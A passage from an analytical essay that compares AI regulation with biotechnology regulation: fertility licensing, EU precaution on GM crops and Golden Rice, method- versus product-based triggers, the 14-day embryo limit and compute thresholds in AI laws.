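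Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but that governments could develop them. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. Approval before sale came in the 1930s, after a crisis, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. Lighter rules on AI could similarly give regulators experience and lead to better tests. They acknowledge the risk that the first severe failure of AI may be much harder to recover from than a bad medicine.

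### The disclosure laws that exist

American states have begun with lighter rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

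| | British fertility law | US law on IVF reporting | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed first? | Yes, for each clinic and research project | No | No |
| What the operator discloses | Records of patients, treatments and births | Yearly treatment data and results | Safety frameworks and serious incidents |
| Outside checks | Government inspectors, normally every year | CDC checks on data; private accreditation of laboratories | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
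| Main sanction | Loss of licence, or prison | Public listing as a non-reporter | Fines, up to $1 million in New York for a first violation |

These laws resemble the American approach to IVF more than the British one, but with stronger penalties. A developer must explain how it handles danger, but it can train and release a model without a regulator's approval.

Disclosure probably puts less pressure on an AI company than on a fertility clinic. Patients care about a clinic's success rate and can go elsewhere if it is poor, so most clinics want to report. An AI company's customers can see whether its model is useful, but much of the harm from a catastrophic failure would fall on people who aren't its customers. Published frameworks therefore matter mainly if regulators, journalists or auditors read them and can put pressure on a company that ignores its promises.

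### Capture, incumbents and expertise

Critics of licensing fear that companies would end up controlling the regulator. The HFEA's membership rules partly address this by preventing the industry from filling the board with its own people. But the HFEA gets much of its money from licence and treatment fees, and even a lay board relies on specialists for evidence. AI companies also have far more money than fertility clinics to spend on lobbying the politicians who appoint board members. Splitting the decision, as Britain did for mitochondrial donation, would help more than lay membership alone, because a company would have to win over the legislature and the scientific reviewers as well as the board.

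A second worry is that licences protect established firms. Carpenter and Ezell accept that large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Their argument also implies that a regulator may come to find a lack of competition convenient, because an industry with few producers is easier to license. The only clinic licensed for mitochondrial donation belongs to the team that pioneered the method in Britain. Supporters of licensing reply that a threshold like New York's would exempt small developers, and that the cost of training already keeps most of them from building frontier models. This reply is strong for start-ups that build on other companies' models but weaker for a new rival about to cross the threshold.

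Carpenter suggests that governments may be able to reverse AI policies more easily than other policies, which would make a mistaken licensing scheme less harmful. The HFEA's survival is a reason to doubt this, because even a government that wants to abolish a regulator finds it difficult once the regulator has staff, fees and clients who have adapted to its rules.

The shortage of expertise is the most immediate obstacle. In 2022 American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing on that scale exists for AI. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that a regulator would inspect. Inspectors need training, access and the power to demand records, but they do not need to be able to build a frontier model, just as the HFEA's inspectors do not need to have invented a fertility treatment. The audits that Illinois will require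 from 2028 could train some of the people a future licensing body would need, although developers will also compete to hire them.

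## What did precaution do to genetically modified crops, and at what cost?

Fertility treatment in Britain grew tenfold under advance approval. The European Union (EU) requires advance approval for genetically modified (GM) crops too, but its farmers grow only one. This is partly because of the precautionary principle, a rule about how governments should act before anyone knows whether something is dangerous.

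### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle therefore allows governments to act early but does not specify how. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, is much stronger. It covers threats of even minor harm to health or the environment, and requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe.

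The EU's treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gave a fairly weak reading. Precautionary measures should be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones. Officials should weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as new evidence arrives. A government may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, adds that the government must decide this case by case.

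EU lawmakers have already decided that a GM crop is illegal until its developer obtains approval, as a medicine or a pesticide is. The EU therefore has a strong precautionary rule for GM crops, even though its general precautionary principle is weak.

### From dossier to deadlock

A developer tests a genetically modified crop in a closed laboratory or greenhouse, then in field trials, and then sells it, relaxing containment only if the results of each step support the next. To sell the crop, the developer submits a dossier that describes the inserted DNA, compares the plant with a conventional counterpart and reports tests for poisons and allergens. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the dossier and gives an opinion.

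National governments then vote. Lubieniechi and colleagues explain that approval needs 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no such majority for or against, an appeal committee votes. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission must decide.

The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026) follows one crop through these stages. The maize tolerates two weedkillers, glyphosate and glufosinate. In April 2024 Bayer applied to renew its EU permit, which covers selling products from the maize but not growing it. EFSA published a favourable opinion in November 2025. Governments failed to reach a majority on 27 April 2026 and again on 2 June, and the Commission renewed the permit on 29 June. The EU had first authorised the maize in 2015, and the renewal took 26 months.

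Parliament, which has no veto, objected nine days later, as it had in 74 resolutions on GM products during its previous two terms. Its members complained that EFSA's GM panel does not assess weedkiller residues on the plants, and that the EU stopped allowing its own farmers to use glufosinate in 2018. They also see a "democratic deficit" when the Commission approves products that most governments have not supported. The Commission replies that the law obliges it to decide.

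The deadlock is convenient for many governments. A minister can abstain or vote no, and livestock farmers still get their imported feed.

### The moratorium and the trade dispute

From October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops for more than five years. Several governments said in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products, but no law imposed the halt. Europeans had just lived through a series of food-safety failures, and environmental groups were campaigning hard against the crops. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the EU passed the new rules.

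In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules let a country restrict imports to protect health or the environment, but only if it bases the restriction on a risk assessment. A WTO panel's report of September 2006 was by far the longest in the organization's history, according to *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007).

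The panel found undue delay in the handling of 24 of 27 products. It also ruled against nine bans by individual countries, including France, Germany and Italy, because none was based on a proper risk assessment. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, the panel found that there was enough evidence to carry out such assessments. Global Farmer Network, which campaigns for GM crops, fairly points out in *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system* that the EU's own scientists had already judged these products acceptable.

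The WTO panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe, so Lubieniechi and colleagues overstate the ruling when they report that it found no evidence for the EU's claims of risk. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written from the defenders' side, notes that the three countries had not challenged the EU's approval law. The EU lost because it had delayed approvals and because its members had not done the required risk assessments. It could keep a demanding test if it applied the test within a reasonable time.

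The ruling changed little on European farms. The only GM crop they grow is MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide and was approved in 1998. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, expected Spain to plant almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, about 95% of the EU total. Portugal grew the rest. The EU total was 136,338 hectares in 2016, according to *Europe*, by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops. Farmers worldwide planted 190 million hectares of GM crops in 2019.

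The EU has approved one other GM crop for growing since 2000, a potato that spent 13 years under review. Its developer, BASF, withdrew it after two years of limited production. Since 2015, EU governments have been able to ban GM cultivation in their own countries without giving a scientific reason, and most have. A 2026 law eases the rules for some gene-edited plants but leaves older kinds of GM crop under the existing system.

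### How good is the evidence of safety?

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications on 20 years of commercial GM crops. It found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It still advised regulators to watch for unexpected environmental effects.

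EU-funded research reached a similar conclusion. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, count 131 such projects over 25 years, involving more than 500 research groups. The projects found GM methods no riskier than conventional breeding. This evidence is especially persuasive because many EU member governments had no wish to promote the crops.

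Supporters also cite 4,485 favourable risk assessments by regulators up to 2019, a count from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops. The count overstates the strength of the evidence, because many countries assess the same crop separately and rely heavily on data from its developer.

The evidence is weaker on how the crops change farming. Lubieniechi and colleagues report that GM crops reduced pesticide use worldwide by 7.2% between 1996 and 2020. Parliament cites studies in which weedkiller-tolerant crops led farmers to spray more, largely because weeds became resistant. Both can be true, since farmers can spray less insecticide on a crop that makes its own but may spray more weedkiller on a crop that survives it. Testing whether the maize is safe to eat would not resolve the disagreement over pesticide use.

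### What does approval cost?

Lubieniechi and colleagues write that the cost of regulatory approval has passed $100 million per crop. Their source is a 2022 report for CropLife, the trade association of the large seed and pesticide companies, which want cheaper approval. According to that report, a new trait takes an average of 16.5 years and about $115 million to get from the first research to the first sale, but regulation accounts for a little over a third of that money. Ludlow and colleagues, who also favour lighter rules, warn that such estimates need careful interpretation.

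Estimates of the cost of delay need the same care. Ludlow and colleagues cite a study that put the loss from Australian states holding back GM canola, an oilseed, at A$485 million. Stuart Smyth co-wrote that study and both articles quoted here. The two articles report that Europe's share of global agricultural research spending fell from a third in 1995 to under 8% by 2013 or 2014. But the page they cite, from CropLife's European branch, is about research on chemical pesticides, so it shows little about GM crops.

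Large firms dominate the industry. Of 147 approvals in Canada for plants with new traits, 89% went to multinationals and only one to a public plant breeder. Maize, soybean, cotton and canola made up more than 98% of the world's GM crop area in 2019. Public bodies brought a GM flax and a GM papaya to market before 2000, but few have brought a GM crop to market since.

Critics blame precaution for this, and a fixed cost of tens of millions of dollars does favour a company that can spread it over a huge crop. But Canada, the critics' own model of sensible regulation, has approvals as concentrated as Argentina's. Patents and the small market for most vegetables probably matter too. The critics can answer that a Canadian exporter also needs approval in Europe and Asia, so strict rules there raise costs in Canada.

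### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the hardest case for defenders of precaution. Scientists added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills children in countries where poor families eat little besides rice. The inventors announced Golden Rice in 2000. Regulation does not explain all of the delay that followed, because the first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much and a later one yielded poorly.

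In the Philippines, the public institute PhilRice applied for field trials of Golden Rice in February 2017. It got permission for the trials in May 2019 and the world's first permit to grow the rice commercially in July 2021. Farmers in selected provinces began planting in 2022. That October, the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice and an insect-resistant aubergine from a public university. The court sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the rice permit on 17 April 2024.

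The judgment, by Ong (2024), discusses at length how the government had regulated the crops. Officials monitored insects in the fields but not the health of people who ate Golden Rice, because they had accepted that it was equivalent to ordinary rice. They relied on scientific journals and public complaints to learn of problems, but people had to complain through a website that many farmers could not access. Neither crop had to be labelled. One of Golden Rice's developers told the judges that it "announces itself" because it is yellow.

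The judges also found a procedural fault. A local safety committee for the field trial should have included an elected official, but none joined until July 2019, two months after the trial permit was issued. The judges held that this invalidated both the trial permit and the commercial permit that followed.

The judges did not need to find that the rice had harmed anyone. They cited the weak version of the principle, which allows courts to act despite a lack of full scientific certainty. Yet they banned commercial growing until the government submitted "proof of safety", which the strong version requires. Nobody can prove that a food will never cause harm, so the length of such a ban depends largely on how much evidence a court will accept.

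PhilRice appealed. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 and the ban remained in force, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Precaution stopped two crops from public institutions, while GM maize, the country's main commercial GM crop, spread to 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 the government approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, also from public institutes.

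MASIPAG wants the government to suspend the new rice too. It argues in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) that malnutrition comes from poverty and falling wages, and that GM seed makes small farmers dependent on companies. The complaint about dependence fits commercial maize better than rice from public institutes. Supporters of GM crops have been lobbying as well. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a workshop ISAAA held with Bayer in September 2025, while the Golden Rice case was before the Supreme Court. The participants, who included judges, called for a "calibrated, risk-based" use of the precautionary principle.

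### Was the caution a mistake?

Critics say that precaution kept safe and useful crops from farmers and poor consumers, and left the market to companies rich enough to wait for approval. Their main objection is that the rules did not relax as the evidence grew. Scientists at Asilomar recommended strict rules at first, and NIH loosened its guidelines within a few years, whereas EU governments still deadlock over products that EFSA has repeatedly cleared.

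Defenders of precaution answer that nobody had 20 years of evidence in 1998. They argue that a government's decision to wait for tests that later turn out well is no more a mistake than insuring a house that never burns down. They add that people had concerns besides safety, such as who owns the seed and how much weedkiller farmers use. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international treaty, allows governments to consider some social and economic effects when they decide on GM imports.

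The defenders of precaution are right about the early years, but their argument gets weaker with each favourable review. The Commission itself said in 2000 that precautionary measures should change when the evidence does. In 2026 the remaining disagreement is mostly about farming and trade. EU procedure gives governments few places to argue about these openly, so they do it through votes on whether a particular maize is safe. The 2015 opt-out let countries be more honest, because they could refuse to grow a crop without pretending to have found a danger.

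Europe also lost less by being cautious than it appears, because other countries were not as cautious. European farmers could import GM feed, and much of the long-term evidence on GM crops came from places that had gone ahead with them and would not exist if every country had waited.

### The burden of proof for AI

Under either version of the principle, an AI developer should produce most of the evidence about its model, since it has the model, the staff and the test results. The dispute is over what happens when that evidence is inconclusive. The developer must wait if it bears the burden of proof, but the model goes on sale if the regulator bears it.

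GM developers have a safety standard they can meet because they can compare modified maize with ordinary maize. Frontier AI has no conventional counterpart. A company could show that a new model is no more dangerous than one already in use. That might work for small upgrades, but it would not work for models with new abilities, which worry people most. Demanding "proof of safety" for those models would amount to a ban.

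European agriculture shows that a delay can last, although the usual argument for putting the burden on developers assumes that a delay, unlike a catastrophe, can be undone. Guerrero reports that Spanish companies and universities have little interest in developing GM crops because they doubt they could ever sell them. Delay can also cause permanent harm, since a child who goes blind while a court considers Golden Rice will not regain their sight when the court lifts its ban.

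Similar losses are possible if AI speeds up medical research. Suppose that a year's delay costs B lives that AI would have saved, that a catastrophe would kill H people, and that the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by d. The delay saves lives on balance if

d × H > B

If B is 100,000 and H is one billion, d must be greater than 1 in 10,000. People who fear extinction would set H higher, which would lower that threshold. A delay may not meet even a threshold this low, because d is the reduction in risk that the delay achieves, which may be far smaller than the risk itself. A year's delay may not reduce the risk at all if nobody improves the safety tests in that time, or if a less careful rival catches up. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 10,000, so a determined advocate can use the calculation to argue for or against delay.

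The formula is more useful as a reminder to ask what people will learn or build during a proposed delay. The EU was writing new rules during the early European moratorium, but the deadlocks of 2026 are much harder to justify on these grounds. Governments could also apply precaution to the riskiest models and let narrower medical systems go ahead, although this would still lead to avoidable deaths if the most powerful models turned out to be the best at finding cures.

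Caution protects a country less from AI than it protected Europe from genetically modified crops. If American maize had proved harmful, Europeans could have stopped importing it and learned from the damage. A country that declines to build dangerous AI remains exposed if another country builds it and loses control. This strengthens the case for international precaution and weakens the case for one country acting alone.

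### What the Commission can do about AI

In *Can AI regulators learn from the life sciences?* (2021), Bristows, a law firm that advises businesses, argued that the EU's GM rules had come too early and ended up burdening precise gene editing while exempting plants and animals with random mutations caused by radiation. The firm urged the EU not to make the same mistake in its draft AI Act.

For general-purpose models, by contrast, the final Act lets companies release a model without permission. The Commission relies instead on enforcement powers it gained in August 2026, described in The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to fix the problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

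| | GM crop | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before sale | Required | Not required |
| Who has to make the case | The developer, for approval | The Commission, for a restriction |
| Who decides | National governments, then the Commission if they deadlock | The Commission |
| If nobody decides | The crop stays off the market | The model stays on the market |
| Later control | Import permits expire after ten years | The Commission can investigate or restrict at any time |
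| Maximum fine | Set by each country | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI rules avoid the worst feature of the GM system, because governments cannot delay a model by failing to agree. But the rules also make it more likely that a harmful model will be allowed, because the Commission has to notice the danger, gather evidence and act while people are already using the model. Its staff must also keep up with companies that release new models every few weeks.

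Withdrawing a model cannot recall open weights or undo an attack that the model has already helped someone carry out. The Commission would have to act earlier to prevent such harms, but the Act gives it no general power to approve or refuse a model before release.

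## Should rules attach to the method, the product or a fixed limit?

European farmers can grow a weedkiller-tolerant sunflower without GM approval if its breeder produced the tolerance by treating seeds with chemicals. If the breeder had inserted a gene for the same tolerance, the sunflower would need a dossier, an EFSA opinion and a vote. The breeder's method is the regulatory trigger here, meaning the feature that brings something under a rule. Canada regulates by product instead, so a plant with a new trait needs an assessment however its breeder made it. Lawmakers can also set a fixed limit, such as a day in an embryo's growth or an amount of training compute.

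### Europe's rule about methods

EU law defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. When lawmakers wrote the definition, breeders had long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, a technique called mutagenesis, and the law exempted the resulting organisms. Gene editing then made it possible to cause a chosen mutation without leaving foreign DNA in the plant, and many scientists expected the exemption to cover that too.

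Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations argued in court that newer mutagenesis techniques should not be exempt from the EU's GMO rules. On 25 July 2018 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, largely agreed. Its *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) explains that all mutagenesis produces GMOs, but only techniques with a long safety record are exempt. According to the court, newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene, and they produce new varieties far faster than the old ones. Exempting them would therefore go against the precautionary principle.

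Many scientists thought the ruling was absurd. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes the Swedish researcher Stefan Jansson, who had photographed his edited cabbage before and after it was issued: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO."

The judges reasonably treated decades of uneventful use as evidence of safety, but that evidence does not show that random mutation is safer than editing. Radiation can leave a plant with many changes that nobody has identified, while editing is usually meant to make one or a few changes that a laboratory can check. By 2021 the Commission had concluded that the GMO laws were unfit for plants made by some of the new techniques.

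### America's product rule and its hidden test of method

The United States faced the same choice in the 1980s. Its Coordinated Framework of 1986 had existing agencies regulate biotechnology under existing laws. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* describes how they divide the work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles plants that make pesticides, the FDA handles food safety, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to other plants.

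Val Giddings, a former vice president of the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the framework with making America the leader in GM crops. In CNAS's *Biotech Matters* (2024) he argues that a rule should start from a plausible hazard, because a product without a hazardous trait poses no risk however much people are exposed to it. He also points out that USDA issued its crop rules quickly, while both the guidance for microbes and animals and the products themselves came later. This suggests that clear rules mattered as well as the choice of what triggers regulation.

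In practice, USDA's rules depended heavily on the method. The department had legal power over plant pests, so it regulated an engineered plant if the developer had used a pest to make it. Most developers had, because they used a soil bacterium to carry genes into plants, and that bacterium is a plant pest. A developer who shot the same gene in on metal particles could avoid regulation. In 2011 USDA decided on these grounds that it had no authority over a weedkiller-tolerant lawn grass. In 2016 it likewise declined to regulate a mushroom edited to brown more slowly.

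USDA spent 16 years trying to fix this. It announced a review in 2004, proposed new rules in 2008 and adopted the final SECURE rule in May 2020. The rule exempted some engineered plants that breeders could also have developed conventionally. Main (2024), in *Court Rules USDA's GE Crop Rules Break Law, Must Be Reworked*, reports that close to 100 plants had received exemptions by the time a court struck the rule down.

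The National Family Farm Coalition and other groups concerned with farmers, food safety and the environment challenged the rule. On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato held that the department had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously", according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024). In American law, this means that the department had not justified its decision properly. He cancelled the rule for the future. *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, a notice from APHIS, the USDA branch in charge, explains that earlier exemptions stayed valid.

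The old test therefore returned. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* says it depends largely on whether a developer used a plant pest. In May 2026 USDA asked the public for ideas about a replacement. In its request, quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, USDA concedes that the restored rules "do not take clear notice" of major advances since the late 1980s, and adds that its reviews have found no distinct set of risks in engineered plants.

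### The EU's compromise of 2026

Europe was meanwhile moving towards the product. On 17 June 2026 it adopted a law on plants made with "new genomic techniques", chiefly gene editing. The law sorts them into two categories. To qualify for category 1, a plant must be one that could also have arisen in nature or by conventional breeding. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) turns that idea into numbers:

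- Each targeted edit may insert or replace at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, but may delete any number.
- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such edits.
- A breeder may also insert longer stretches of DNA from plants that could be crossed with the crop, provided that this does not create a new kind of gene.
- The whole plant may have at most 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes.

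| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that meet the criteria above and have no excluded trait | All other plants that the law covers |
| Before release or sale | Officials verify that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and approval, as for GM crops |
| Labels | On seed and other planting material | On seed, food and feed |
| Can a country ban cultivation? | Not under the GM opt-out | Yes |
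| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Officials have 30 working days to report on a request for a field trial of a category 1 plant. If nobody objects, the decision should come within about 11 weeks, and the plant can later go on sale without a second check. Renewing the import permit for Bayer's maize took 26 months.

The excluded traits are tolerance to weedkillers and production of a known insecticide. A plant with either goes into category 2, however small the edit. This is a product test. Lawmakers cited resistant weeds and heavier spraying as reasons to exclude weedkiller tolerance, but conceded that these problems can arise "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the chemically mutated sunflower remains exempt from GMO approval because the law covers only plants made by the listed techniques. Plants with genes from species that cannot be crossed with them stay under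 the old GMO rules.

The new law thus combines all three approaches. Whether it applies depends on the method, fixed limits determine the category of most plants, and the trait overrides those limits in two cases. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) notes that the large seed companies had long wanted rules based on a plant's characteristics.

The numerical limits are easier to apply than to justify. The limit of 20 changes applies to each set of chromosomes, so wheat, which has six sets, is allowed 120, as the campaign group Inf'OGM points out. More importantly, the number of DNA letters changed is a weak guide to the effect. In people, a change to one letter causes sickle-cell disease, while many longer changes do nothing noticeable. Supporters can answer that conventional breeding also produces harmful changes and that ordinary food and seed laws still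 apply. This is reasonable for familiar crops, but it relies on experience with breeding rather than on the limit itself.

According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Edited plants remain under the GMO rules until then, ten years after the court ruled that those rules covered them.

### Why 14 days?

The best-known fixed limit in biotechnology, in force in many countries, prohibits growing a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. An American ethics board proposed the limit in 1979. Mary Warnock's committee recommended it for Britain in 1984, and Parliament wrote it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

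Around day 15 a faint line called the primitive streak appears on the embryo and marks the axis of the future body. Until about then the embryo can still split into twins, so some philosophers argue that it is not yet one individual. At that stage it also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. None of this proves that research is right on day 13 and wrong on day 15. Some of Warnock's committee opposed embryo research altogether, and many scientists would have liked a longer limit. The committee set the limit in days because anyone can count days, whereas people could argue about stages of development.

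The rule lasted partly because it hardly restricted researchers, who for decades could not keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Supporters of research could accept a limit that no experiment could yet reach, and opponents gained a firm legal barrier.

In May 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reported growing human embryos for 12 or 13 days, stopping to stay within the 14-day limit. This is better evidence for the rule than the earlier decades of compliance, because these scientists may have been able to continue. But calls to revise the limit followed immediately. Researchers want to study the third and fourth weeks, when the main body plan forms and many miscarriages and birth defects may begin.

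In 2021 the main international society of stem-cell researchers took growing human embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion. In November 2024 the HFEA backed an extension to 28 days, but only Parliament can make that change. Opponents say that a limit is worthless if people move it as soon as it begins to restrict research. Supporters reply that Warnock's committee struck a bargain for its own time and that Parliament is the right body to strike another. The supporters' case is stronger if Parliament decides openly, after hearing people who never wanted the research, than if the limit moves just because scientists can now grow embryos past it.

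A fixed limit also depends on a clear definition of what is being counted. The 1990 Act described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning does not involve fertilisation, so in 2001 a judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. Parliament quickly banned placing them in a womb, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. The problem returned in 2023, when scientists in Israel described structures grown from stem cells, without egg or sperm. These resembled a 14-day embryo but had no day of fertilisation from which to count.

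### What should trigger a rule on AI?

The most common numerical limit for AI is training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", so its developer must evaluate it and limit the dangers. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute is a measure of method, since it is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and people can infer little about the finished model from it. Lawmakers like it because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

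Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation. Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that better algorithms and data cut the requirement to a third each year. After t years a developer needs

C(t) = 2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

| Years from now | Compute needed for the same ability | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
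|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The model falls below California's threshold after about eight months and the EU's after about two years and nine months, although it remains just as dangerous. If the requirement only halved each year, this would take one year and a little over four years, respectively.

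Lawmakers need to decide what a compute threshold should cover before they can know whether to raise or lower it. If they care about a particular ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, they should lower it each year. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, they may need to raise it, because companies also use more compute for ordinary models as chips improve.

Wang and Barocas argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) that compute and model size are easy to measure but are poor guides to many harms. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories or draft legal documents, and each use can cause different harms. A rule based on compute that covers all these uses will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses and their effects, and use technical proxies like these sparingly.

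This argument is persuasive for the uses they list, but less so for theft of the weights, an escape from a test environment or help with a biological weapon. Those dangers depend on how capable the model is, and compute is at least a rough guide to capability.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Very large models, before training starts | Equally able models trained more efficiently |
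| Measured capabilities | Danger thresholds in company safety frameworks | Dangerous models of any size, if the tests work | Abilities that testers fail to find |
| Use | The EU's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring | Harm to identifiable people | Models that are stolen, or that a company uses in secret |
| Size of developer | $500 million in yearly revenue in California and New York | Firms that can afford to comply | A small firm with a powerful model |

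A trigger based on capabilities comes closest to the danger itself, but someone must test a model to find out whether the rule covers it, so the law needs another trigger to decide who must test. The AI Act combines compute and capabilities. A model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be covered, though the developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it has comparable abilities or reach. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers that exceed both a compute limit and a revenue limit.

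### The case for regulating applications

In Microsoft's podcast interview *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), the bioethicist Alta Charo defends the American preference for regulating uses: "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing." She distinguishes a hazard, meaning something that can go wrong, from a risk, which also depends on how likely it is to cause harm. Gene editing always carries the hazard of changing the wrong stretch of DNA, but the risk is much greater in a patient who will live with the mistake than in a familiar organism that never leaves the laboratory.

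The strictness of the rule then depends on how familiar the product is. A new drug needs approval before sale because doctors know little about it and it could cause serious injury. A food much like those already on the market can go on sale with notice to the FDA, which can withdraw it if a problem appears.

Charo admits that this system leaves gaps. The FDA eventually decided to treat the DNA used to alter an animal as a veterinary drug. That made little sense for a mosquito edited so it could not spread dengue fever, and the agencies took time to agree on who was responsible. An AI system that gives both medical and financial advice could similarly be left without a clear regulator.

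Daniel Kluttz, who oversees sensitive uses of AI at Microsoft, called her remarks "music to my ears". Since 2019 the company has required its teams to report a project if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life chances, cause serious injury or violate human rights. This shows a trigger based on use can work inside a company. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the argument, though, because rules on uses place many duties on the businesses that buy AI.

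The analogy is weaker at the earliest stage. American biologists who work with recombinant DNA usually have to submit their plans to their university's biosafety committee before anyone thinks of a product, so their laboratory work is itself a regulated application. Few AI laws treat training or internal use that way. A government that copied only the product rules would leave out one of the reasons the American system works.

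### Australia's broader trigger

Australia offers the opposite model. The legal scholar Haris Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), compares its Gene Technology Act with the EU's AI Act, chiefly for AI in health care. The Australian Act covers "any technique for the modification of genes", and forbids all work with GMOs unless it falls into one of four groups:

- work that the national regulator has licensed
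- low-risk work that an institution must notify
- basic laboratory work on a list of exemptions
- work that a minister has allowed in an emergency

Before deciding whether to license the release of a GMO, the regulator writes a risk assessment and management plan, typically 40 to 80 pages long, and consults a committee of scientists. The regulator considers dangers to people and the environment but gives no weight to economic benefits.

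Yusoff argues that Australia's gene law catches problems during research, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly applies when a company is about to sell a system and leaves much of the assessment to that company. Yusoff therefore concludes that Australia should borrow from its own gene law and not only from Europe. An official review of the Australian scheme reached a similar view in 2018, reasoning that a trigger based on method lets the regulator follow products with no history of safe use.

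The description fits the AI Act's rules on hiring or medical software better than its rules on the largest models. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, so the duty can arise before the model is finished. Gene technology mostly takes place in institutions that a regulator can accredit, but a student can train a small neural network on a laptop. An Australian-style Act for AI would therefore need a very long list of exemptions or a minimum size, and compute is the obvious way to set that minimum.

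### Who should be able to move the line?

No regulatory trigger holds up in every respect as technology changes. Rules on uses stay relevant longest for harms that people already understand. For example, discrimination in hiring is the same wrong whatever software causes it. A broad definition of the method, like Australia's, is the least likely to miss a new technique. Precise numerical limits go out of date fastest but are the easiest to apply.

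Who should be able to change a numerical limit depends on what the limit represents. The 14-day limit is a moral compromise, and no experiment could show that it should be 16 days. An elected legislature should decide whether to change it, even though that makes change slow. A limit of 20 nucleotides or 10²⁵ FLOP is an estimate that serves as a proxy for something else, so new evidence can show that it is wrong. Experts should be able to correct it without waiting for a new law.

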